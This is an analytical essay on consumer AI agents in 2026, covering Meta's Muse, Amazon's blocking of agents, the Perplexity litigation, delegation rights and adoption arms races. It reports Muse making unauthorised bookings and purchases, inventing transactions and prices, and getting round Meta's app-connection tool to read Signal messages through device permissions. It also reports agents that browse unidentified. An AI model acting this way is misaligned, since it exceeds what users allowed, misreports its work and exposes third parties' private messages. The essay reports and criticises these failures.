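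Prices are falling, too. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that in November Meta released Muse Ember, a small model for the routine work that agents repeat, at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, an agent that read five million tokens a day would still cost $15 a month, most of a $20 subscription. A supplier that gives such an agent away has a strong reason to make it do less or find someone else to pay.

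### Whether the race costs safety

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the company's AI agent, Muse, had done against their wishes (The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*). One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others said it had reported transactions that never took place, or had made up prices for things they then bought, which cost them money. According to The Week, another employee complained that Muse had moved their dog to a premium insurance plan at $888 a month instead of $200.

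The best-documented case concerns Signal, a messaging service that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. An employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had never connected the app. A colleague found that Muse's default set-up on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which contain the text of incoming messages. Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When the testers asked for Signal messages, Muse bypassed the tool that Meta provides for connecting apps and used permissions from its installation. On an Android phone, it read the notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with the accessibility settings that Apple provides for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

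The reports about bank accounts are more alarming but less certain. Muse told one employee, in the middle of messages about fishing weather and tides, that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it, and he feared that he was seeing someone else's balances. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was giving people other users' data or making it up. If the data belonged to other users, it would mean that Meta had failed to keep one user's machine separate from another's.

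Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, that Meta had already dealt with them, and that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. The claim about permissions is true of the Signal case only in a narrow sense. The employee may have accepted a request about notifications during set-up, but she did not know that this would give Muse access to her encrypted messages. A member of the Muse team had described a similar report of a mix-up in late September as a glitch that Meta fixed the same day, but the fishing message dates from November.

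Two dozen posts are too few to estimate a failure rate for an app with more than 10 million downloads, and many came from a group meant for employees to report faults. The posts also don't show whether competition caused the faults, because a company with no rivals might have released the same bugs.

The evidence on whether competition made Meta less careful is mixed. The company delayed Muse's release in April. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that in June it was hiring three of the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI. Vishal Shah, a vice-president at Meta, said the extra work had let the company "hit the minimum bar" for releasing Muse to the public. But Meta launched it in a week when its own staff were still reporting serious flaws. It also did not wait for a version, planned for later in the year, that would encrypt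 a user's whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. Each month of delay would have given Instinct and OpenAI more time to sign up the same people. Competition probably affected how many known problems Meta was willing to launch with, although no public document shows that Meta accepted them in order to launch sooner.

### Whether trust and liability are enough

Zuckerberg has dismissed calls for industry-wide AI safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal risk, and he cites Muse's protections as an example.

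The argument about trust has some support. An agent is useless until people give it access to their accounts, so a reputation for leaking data should hurt its supplier more than it would a maker of games. Stanton says each successful action by an agent adds a little to her trust and that a single unapproved action can destroy it. Meta advertised Muse largely on its security, and it delayed the product, apparently without any regulator telling it to.

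However, the risk of losing trust only restrains a supplier if people notice its failures. The employee with the Signal message learned what Muse could read because Muse happened to mention it. If Muse had read the same notifications without mentioning it, Meta would have lost no trust. People also need a better product to turn to. In *Grok Bot*, the software developer Tsai (2026) wrote that he doesn't trust SpaceXAI or Meta with his data but that Siri doesn't seem able to do much. He guessed that most people will "throw caution to the wind in order to get results". This is only one person's guess, but Muse's popularity in its first months is consistent with it.

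Liability restrains suppliers only to the extent that they pay for the harm. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does. Earlier in the year, Meta did the same with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it had bought. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* describes terms that make users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions. Instinct's terms in August allowed its agent to make purchases and enter into agreements in the user's name.

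Suppose a fix costs $1 million and would prevent $2 million in losses from bad bookings. A supplier that had to cover all those losses would make the fix. If its terms made it liable for only a quarter of them, the fix would save it $500,000, and it would go ahead only if it expected the fix to prevent at least another $500,000 in business lost to bad publicity.

Terms of service do not remove every legal risk, because they cannot override consumer or data protection law and they bind only the person who accepts them. The sister who wrote the Signal message had no agreement with Meta. Her loss of privacy is an externality that neither her sister's trust in Muse nor Meta's terms would resolve. She would have to learn of it before she could decide whether it was worth a lawsuit.

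Regulators can act where a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. Before Muse's British launch, Meta talked to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also protects consumers. On 24 November the ICO said Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The CMA said its discussions had led to changes intended to make the app's terms fairer, and its chief executive promised to watch the service closely and act if concerns arose, according to The Paypers. Zuckerberg could fairly cite this as an example of legal risk improving a product without a new law. But Meta changed its terms for Britain after a regulator raised them, and by then it had been offering Muse to Americans for more than two months.

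## Shops, banks and phone makers that limit agents

Suppliers race to release agents, but they don't control the websites and phones that agents have to use. Muse can look for a cheaper insurer only on websites that allow it, and it can read a message only if the phone gives it access. Some of the companies that run those websites or make those phones have reasons to block agents, and a few of them sell their own agents.

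An agent needs permission from both its user and the platform, meaning the company that runs the website. When the driver gives Muse the password to her account with an insurer, she permits it to do what she could do there herself. But Muse still lacks the platform's permission if the insurer's terms forbid automated log-ins. People rarely notice the difference, because opening an account gives them both kinds of permission.

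### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and Meta had declined.

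Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would use the store. It says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' passwords, and scrapes data from their accounts. It also complains that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without taking their shopping history into account. According to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves by adding a short piece of text to each request they send to the site.

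Meta did not respond when journalists asked about the block. It said at the launch that Muse never sees the passwords it uses. This doesn't contradict Amazon, because Meta can hide a password from the AI model and still keep it on its own computers, where a thief who broke in might find it.

The complaint that agents don't identify themselves is the strongest on security grounds, because software that logs in as a customer and moves quickly through her account can look much like a thief with a stolen password. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, which gives suppliers a reason not to identify their agents. The complaint about personalised pages has little to do with security, and some customers may prefer results that ignore their past purchases.

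Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly right, because a delivery app sells the restaurant's meals through its own storefront, whereas Muse logs in to the customer's existing Amazon account.

Amazon also competes with Muse through Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' websites. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon says its outside shopping feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. However, Herrera notes that Amazon includes brands automatically until they do. Amazon can fairly complain that Meta refused to leave, but its own practice weakens any objection that Meta didn't ask first.

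Amazon also has an advertising business to protect, worth more than $68 billion according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon earns $2 on a typical order and $3 from the advertisements the customer sees while shopping. If it admits agents, it earns only the $2. If it blocks them, it earns $5 from each customer who shops by hand and nothing from each customer who lets the agent buy elsewhere. Blocking earns Amazon more as long as fewer than 60 per cent of these customers go elsewhere. For a shop that earned $2 on the order but only 50 cents from advertisements, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

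This may be why other retailers have made the opposite choice. Walmart and Best Buy became early partners of Muse, like the British retailers that have agreements with Meta. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, is a partner for some of Muse's shopping features. These companies earn less from advertising than Amazon does, and they may gain customers whose agents Amazon has turned away.

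Amazon may still let Muse in. Around the beginning of December, AdExchanger, citing Fortune, reported that Amazon was discussing a deal with Meta and that the talks hinged on search results and advertisements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that letting in an outside agent is worthwhile only for "a fair exchange of value". If security were the main obstacle, the talks would probably focus on passwords and identification, unless the companies had already settled those. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) also reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, so its objection goes beyond Muse's faults. Some of Amazon's security concerns look real, but its decision on Muse will probably depend on money.

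### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had sued Perplexity over a similar agent ten months earlier, in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

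Amazon won the first round on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's password-protected pages. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to succeed because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a similar earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

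Perplexity told the court that if it were placed under an injunction, it could lose users, market share and its first-mover advantage in AI shopping, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Judge Chesney delayed the order for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, before it had taken effect.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges also worried that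 Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of an AI browser to criminal charges.

The ruling is narrow. The lawyer McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' warning that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agents. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So a customer's permission was enough to defeat the hacking claim for now, but Amazon's permission still matters under contract law. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, who may themselves be breaking Amazon's terms if they are the ones accessing it.

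The ruling may not help Muse. Comet works through the customer's own computer, but Muse browses from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray warns that courts may treat such designs differently. Even with the customer's full permission, an agent could therefore have a weaker legal case than Comet because of where its browser runs.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed parts of this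 complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. At that point Amazon had no injunction against Perplexity but could still pursue those claims. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contacted its store directly on some devices, the main reason for the August ruling will not apply to those devices.

Both sides' accounts of Amazon's motives have some support. Perplexity says Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements, and the size of Amazon's advertising business makes that plausible. But a site owner also has reason to worry when a company sends an unlabelled agent into private accounts after being refused access. *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) describes a proposed class action in which users allege that Comet sent their browsing histories to Perplexity even after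 they opted out. No court has ruled on that claim. If it is true, it would support Amazon's concern about customer data, but it would not show that this concern was why Amazon sued.

### Who should hold the right to delegate

A shop can block an agent and a customer can give it her password, but neither power settles who should decide whether the agent may use her account. In *Delegation Rights*, the economists Zhang and Xu (2026) treat this as a question about property. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to let software use the account on her behalf. She must be able to withdraw the permission, the account remains hers, and the agent may do only what she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses the account. It gives neither her nor the agent's supplier any claim to the platform's servers, and it does not allow the agent to scrape data or get round security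 checks.

Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. Under platform control, Amazon can refuse any agent. Under user control, customers can use any agent to shop there. Under certified delegation, Amazon has to admit agents that meet a safety standard and can refuse the rest.

Their case against platform control is based on the hold-up problem. A supplier may have to spend money adapting its agent to one shop, and it loses that money if the shop later shuts the agent out. Once the supplier has paid, the shop can demand a large share of the proceeds in return for access. A supplier that expects this will invest less, or nothing, even in an agent that would have benefited everyone.

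The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose an agent working smoothly with Amazon would create $90 of value a year for each customer. Under platform control, there is no gain unless the customer, the supplier and Amazon all agree, so each receives $30. Now suppose the customer has a right to use the agent, and that without Amazon's cooperation it would work more clumsily but still create $60. The customer and the supplier then receive $40 each, and Amazon receives $10.

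If adapting the agent costs the supplier $32, the supplier will build it under user control but not under platform control. Under user control, however, the supplier may spend too little on security. Suppose the agent causes $15 of harm a year through fraud and leaked data, the supplier pays $3 of that, and $5 of extra security would prevent all of it. The supplier will not spend $5 to save $3, so others will bear the remaining $12. Requiring certification for access would make the supplier pay for the security.

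| Who decides | Supplier's share | Supplier's costs | Supplier's profit | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $30 | $32 | −$2, so it builds nothing | $0 |
| The customer | $40 | $35 | $5 | $43 |
| The customer, for certified agents only | $40 | $37 | $3 | $53 |

Certification does best here only because of the numbers used. If the paperwork cost the supplier another $4 per customer, the supplier would build nothing. A large company like Meta could spread such a cost over millions of users, but a start-up might not be able to. Certification also did better than the alternatives in Zhang and Xu's simulations, which they present as illustrations rather than estimates of any real dispute.

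The result depends heavily on the assumption that suppliers make investments specific to one platform. Muse was built to use ordinary websites, so most of what Meta spent on it is still useful at Walmart if Amazon shuts it out. Hold-up is therefore a weaker objection to Amazon's block than to one that shuts out a small company whose whole product is built around one store.

The model also assumes that the parties cannot settle everything by contract in advance, because websites and agents keep changing. Meta's agreements with Walmart and Best Buy suggest that companies can sometimes settle enough to reach a deal. But Amazon is large enough to wait before making one, and a deal that gives it a share of the advertising money might benefit Amazon and Meta more than their customers.

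Finally, someone has to judge whether an agent is safe. A certifier could check fairly easily that an agent labels its requests and stops when the customer withdraws permission. Predicting how the agent will behave in someone's account would be harder, given that even Meta's employees were surprised by what Muse did. The standard would also have to be written by someone trustworthy, because Amazon could make it too strict in order to exclude rivals, and the suppliers could make it too weak.

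Certified delegation would, however, remove one incentive for suppliers to hide their agents' identity. At present, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. If Amazon had to admit a certified agent, the supplier could label its requests without losing access. Amazon says Muse browses without identifying itself. An agent that does this would have trouble getting certified, so Zhang and Xu's argument doesn't defend what Meta did in September.

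Zhang and Xu think different platforms need different rules. They see more to gain from protecting agents in shops, where comparing prices mainly benefits the customer. They are more cautious about messaging apps such as China's WeChat, because an agent that reads one person's messages also reads what her friends have written, and they never agreed to that.

### Banks and operating systems

A bank has a better security argument than a shop for refusing agents, because a customer can return a hair dryer but may never recover money that an agent has sent to a fraudster. Many banks also forbid customers to share their passwords. That rule predates AI agents and is awkward to apply to an agent that logs in as the customer. Muse can shop without logging in to a bank because it pays with a single-use card, so a bank's refusal would mainly affect agents that move savings or pay bills from an account.

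Banks also have money at stake. If a customer keeps $10,000 in an account that pays no interest while another bank offers 4 per cent, an agent that moved the money would earn her $400 a year, and her bank would lose a cheap source of funds. The Federal Reserve has also warned about agents and deposits. A bank that let agents read balances but blocked payments to new recipients would be acting mainly on security grounds. It would be harder to defend a policy of letting agents pay bills but stopping them from moving savings to a competitor.

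European Union law already contains something close to certified delegation. The second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed outside firms view a customer's payment account and start payments from it if she consents. The bank cannot refuse simply because it would rather deal with her directly. But the right belongs to licensed firms, so it does not protect an agent that merely types in her password.

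Phone and computer makers control access at a deeper level, because an agent on someone's device can reach an app without permission from the company that made it, as Muse did with Signal. Apple changed macOS permissions in November 2026, and Signal has demanded a way to mark apps as off-limits to agents.

The security case for such a mark is strong. Someone who lets an agent see her screen so that it can fill in forms may also expose every private message that appears there. Asking her permission again would not fully solve this, because the exposure also affects the people who write to her. A mark set by Signal would protect them even if she approved the request without reading it.

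The same mark could also protect incumbents. If any developer could use it, a shop could keep agents out of its app for commercial reasons, much as Amazon has kept Muse off its website. Letting only the user set it would prevent this, but her friends would have to rely on her to protect their messages. Apple could let developers use the mark only in apps that hold other people's private communications, although it would have to decide which apps qualify.

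Apple also has a conflict of interest, since Siri competes with Muse and already acts across the apps on Apple's devices. Tighter permissions would protect users from careless agents, whoever made them. They would give Apple an unfair advantage only if Siri kept access that other agents lost.

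## When other people's agents put pressure on those without one

Where shops and phone makers do allow agents, people who use them may gain at the expense of people who don't. But someone without an agent can fall behind without losing anything. When the driver's agent saves her an afternoon on the phone, for example, her neighbour has no less time than before. He comes under competitive pressure only if her agent leaves him worse off than he was when neither of them had one.

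### Two people who want the same flat

Suppose two people want to rent the same flat, which is worth 10 to each of them. Without agents, each has an even chance of getting it. An agent that answers new listings within seconds costs 2. It raises its user's chance to 0.8 if the other person doesn't have one. If both have agents, the chances are even again.

If only one person has an agent, that person can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and the rival can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2. If both have agents, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The table compares this contest with a task without rivals, in which an agent costs 2 and saves its user time worth 3.

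| Who has an agent | Contest for the flat | Private time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One person | 6 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Both | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

In the contest, each person does better with an agent whatever the other does, getting 6 instead of 5 if the other has no agent and 3 instead of 2 if the other has one. Both therefore buy one and end up with 3, when they would each have had 5 if neither had bought one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rival's agent reduces what a person gets without one from 5 to 2, but it doesn't make buying one more attractive, because the gain from buying is 1 in either case.

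If the agent were free, both people would end up with 5, as before. Nobody would pay more than 3 for it, so the waste is greatest when the price is just under 3. A free agent like the basic version of Muse therefore makes such a contest less wasteful, although its users still spend time instructing and checking it.

When the agent only saves time, both people also adopt it, but both gain, and anyone who declines is no worse off than before. Everybody ends up with an agent in both cases, so we can't tell from a high adoption rate whether people are gaining or just keeping up.

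Many real cases combine the two. If the flat-hunting agent also saved each user time worth 3, a sole user would get 9 and the rival would drop from 5 to 2. If both used it, each would get 6, which is better than the 5 they started with. So strong pressure to adopt an agent doesn't prove that adoption is wasteful.

Insurance customers could come under pressure to get agents if other people's agents push up list prices. Suppose an insurer needs an average of $800 from each customer, and half of its customers have agents that haggle $100 off the list price. The insurer has to set the list price at $850, so customers with agents pay $750 and the others pay $850. Once everybody has an agent, the list price is $900 and everybody pays $800, the same as if nobody had one. Competition between insurers might prevent this. If agents compared quotes so well that insurers had to cut their list prices,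 people without agents would pay less too.

### Job applications written by AI

Applying for work resembles the contest for the flat because several people want the same job. A carefully tailored application used to help employers judge candidates because it took effort to write. In economists' standard account, which goes back to Michael Spence in 1973, such a signal works when it takes able candidates less effort than weak ones, so that mainly the able ones send it.

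In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what AI did to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks such as building a website. They used a language model to score how closely each application for coding work matched the job post. Before AI writing tools became common, an application that was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

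Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without the written signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. Workers' surplus, meaning what they earned beyond their costs, fell by 4 per cent even though they no longer spent effort on writing. Employers gained less than 1 per cent, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers.

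AI saves applicants work, but they lose a way to show which of them are good, and the most able lose the most. In the contest for the flat, by contrast, the two flat-hunters waste the money they spend on their agents.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a writing tool on the same site. In April 2023, Freelancer gave members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. Access to the tool raised workers' chance of a callback, meaning private contact from the employer, by 5.2 per cent, although this estimate was not robust. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. This is competitive pressure in the strict sense. Employers couldn't tell who had used the tool, so other people's use of it meant that workers who still tailored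 each letter by hand got less for their effort.

Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22 per cent. This favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, whereas wages fell by 5 per cent in the simulation. These results may be compatible, because the simulation removed the signal completely, while the tool helped write only about a sixth of the letters and the data end five months after its launch.

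The tool also did much less than an agent could. Workers still chose which jobs to apply for, and the site limited the cheapest eligible plan to 100 bids a month. An agent that found vacancies and applied for them unprompted could cause congestion on top of the loss of the signal.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Haggling over the price of a car is another contest, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its principal's budget. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds. Every model played both roles against every other model. The researchers drew 50 products from a list of 100 and tested each with five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20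 per cent below the wholesale cost.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, with deals in which one side used OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers with a weaker agent took in 7 to 14 per cent less. For a buyer, 2 per cent is $16 on an $800 insurance policy and $600 on a $30,000 car. However, the average payment was about $1.4 million, so property must have dominated the comparison, and the percentages may be a poor guide to cheaper purchases.

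This experiment measures the disadvantage of having a worse agent than the other side. No people bargained in it, so it doesn't show how someone who haggles in person would do. It is therefore evidence of pressure to upgrade an agent rather than to get one in the first place.

Weak agents also made mistakes that could cost far more than 2 per cent. One small Qwen model exceeded its budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent for the strongest bargainers. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets and then accepted a price above retail. Others kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until the rounds ran out. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and got discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets.

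These models are old by the standards of late 2026. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained over both the quantity and the payment in supply contracts, so a good agreement could make both sides better off. The most basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent, and the best models never did. The best models also created more value for the two sides together, achieving 98.9 per cent of what was available, compared with 91 per cent for the basic ones.

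Ability had less effect on how the two sides divided this value. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 70 per cent of the value on average with Qwen models and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. The best Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models. Instructions mattered even more. How patient each agent was told to be accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. A stronger agent therefore protects its user well against ruinous deals, but it doesn't guarantee them a larger share.

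### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its AI model, Claude, interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without asking anyone for approval, and one person ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

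Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

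Each participant took part in about five deals in the market that counted, so a gap of about $2.50 per deal adds up to roughly $14. That is less than a month of Muse's $20 plan costs, but anyone buying a car through an agent would have much more at stake.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku got them. This weakens the idea that competition spreads better agents, because people upgrade in response to a loss only if they know about it, and a buyer rarely finds out what another agent would have paid. But the participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, so they may have been easier to please than ordinary customers.

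### When someone else's agent helps

In the contest for the flat, one person's agent can only gain at the other person's expense, but in trade both sides can gain, so another person's agent may be welcome. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, who knew only their own values. They took turns proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or decline.

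Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn, and they couldn't see whether other players were using it.

Only games with a Delegate showed signs of producing more value for the group than games without AI. Even so, 44 per cent of players said they would choose the Advisor if they played again, and only 19 per cent said they would choose the Delegate. Players often ignored the Advisor. When they asked it for an offer, they changed the offer 29 per cent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger.

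Players in the Delegate games who never used the AI to make an offer earned, on average, 0.218 of the most that their whole group could have made. Players who did use it earned 0.201, and players in games without any AI earned 0.179. In an arms race, the players who never used it should have earned less than 0.179. The researchers attribute the result to the Delegate proposing more valuable swaps than people usually do, which also benefited whoever accepted them. If trade with agents generally works this way, people may have too little reason to get their own, because they can gain from other people's.

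The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the holdouts and players without AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054, when the usual limit is 0.05), and further short after a correction for testing several groups at once. Players also chose whether to use the Delegate, so the holdouts may have been better bargainers. In the Advisor games, holdouts earned no more than players without AI, even though almost as many good AI offers led to trades. Still, the experiment gives no sign that people were worse off for going without the Delegate, which is a reason not to treat every use of agents as an arms race.

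### Pressure to stop checking

Once everybody has an agent, they still have to decide how carefully to check its work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that this choice can be a prisoner's dilemma too. Hila ranks the payoffs without giving them values, but the numbers from the contest for the flat fit that ranking. If two colleagues both check what their AI produces, each gets 5. If one stops checking, she produces more work and gets 6, while her careful colleague looks slow and gets 2. If neither checks, errors build up in work that both rely on, and each gets 3.

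Hila calls the bad outcome "delegation lock-in". People who would rather check their work stop doing so because most others have stopped and they would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The paper gives the benefit of delegating as:

benefit = P ÷ C + r × n

Here P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who work this way, and r is what each of them adds, for instance because it is easier to work like everyone else. Suppose quality starts at 8 and effort at 2, which gives a benefit of 8/2 = 4. Later, errors and fading skills reduce quality to 5, but other users add 2, so the benefit is 5/2 + 2 = 4.5. Each person finds delegating more rewarding than before, although the work has got worse.

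Hila describes two better outcomes. A minority of users might keep checking regardless of what others do, or institutions might require people to disclose their AI use and show where their information came from. Open discussion could also help, because colleagues who have agreed on how to use AI tend to feel bound by the agreement, while those who see only one another's output may copy whoever is fastest.

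The paper contains no data, and its argument depends on careful workers doing badly. On Freelancer they apparently did not. Most people sent the tool's letters with little or no editing, but when the same worker spent one standard deviation more time on a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average rate. Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same person, so this isn't simply a difference between good and bad workers, though people may take more care over jobs that suit them. Freelancers also hurt their own chances when they send a bad letter, so they have much more reason to check than someone whose agent's mistakes affect strangers.

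### Using an agent to stick to a plan

Handing over a decision can also make people cooperate better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people set up an agent before a game and let it play for them. In one kind of game, members of a group contribute towards a shared target, and all risk a loss if the group misses it. Groups whose members chose or programmed agents reached the target more often than groups whose members played for themselves. In other experiments, people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent.

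A likely reason is that the agent works as a commitment. A person who plays for herself may cut her contribution out of annoyance when someone else gives little, but an agent carries on with the plan its user made beforehand. Even when people could revise their instructions, they aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round.

Even with agents, some people gained much more than others, which may explain why most participants said they would rather play for themselves. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, and were willing to exploit the agents. Delegation also made dishonesty more likely, and people preferred agents that would cheat for them covertly.

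Commitment would probably do little to help the two people who want the same flat. Each would have to promise not to get an agent, and neither could check that the other had kept the promise. An agent that adapts, or that its principal can redirect at any time, is also a weaker commitment than a program with a fixed plan. If rival bidders managed to commit their agents to low offers, they would be colluding against the landlord.

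### When better agents cost more

In the contest for the flat, a person who can't afford an agent gets 2 while a richer rival gets 6. Giving everyone a free agent would bring both back to 5. But the relative quality of the agents also matters in a contest, and in Visa's shopping tests the models that cost the most to run passed more often than the cheapest.

Shops may well have better agents than their customers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues worry about shoppers who use small models on their own devices to bargain with merchants' large models in the cloud. They also found that weak agents went over budget more often when the budget was tight, so the people who could least afford to overspend would be most at risk. Agents' habit of settling early instead hurts shoppers with large budgets, because it makes their agents overpay.

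Suppliers could cheaply prevent some of this damage with a simple program, separate from the AI model, that rejects any price above the user's limit. Liang and Xu recommend similar automatic profit checks for basic models. This would stop a weak agent from overdrawing its user's account, but not from paying 2 per cent too much. Anthropic's experiment suggests that customers may not notice the 2 per cent, in which case suppliers will be under little pressure to fix the overpayment.

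A good reply to the worry about inequality is that cheap agents give many people help that only the rich used to have. A wealthy person could always pay an assistant to dispute a bill or spend an afternoon on hold. Someone who now gets this help for free benefits even if a neighbour has a better agent, as long as the task isn't a contest. For example, cancelling a forgotten subscription saves her the same amount whichever agent the neighbour uses. Han and colleagues describe a model of votes on public budgets in which minorities got what they wanted more often when artificial delegates stood in for people who didn't turn up.

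Freelancer's writing tool also improved cover letters most for the people who had tailored them least before. But their letters improved just as employers began to give less weight to letters and more to past work, which an agent can't provide for a newcomer.

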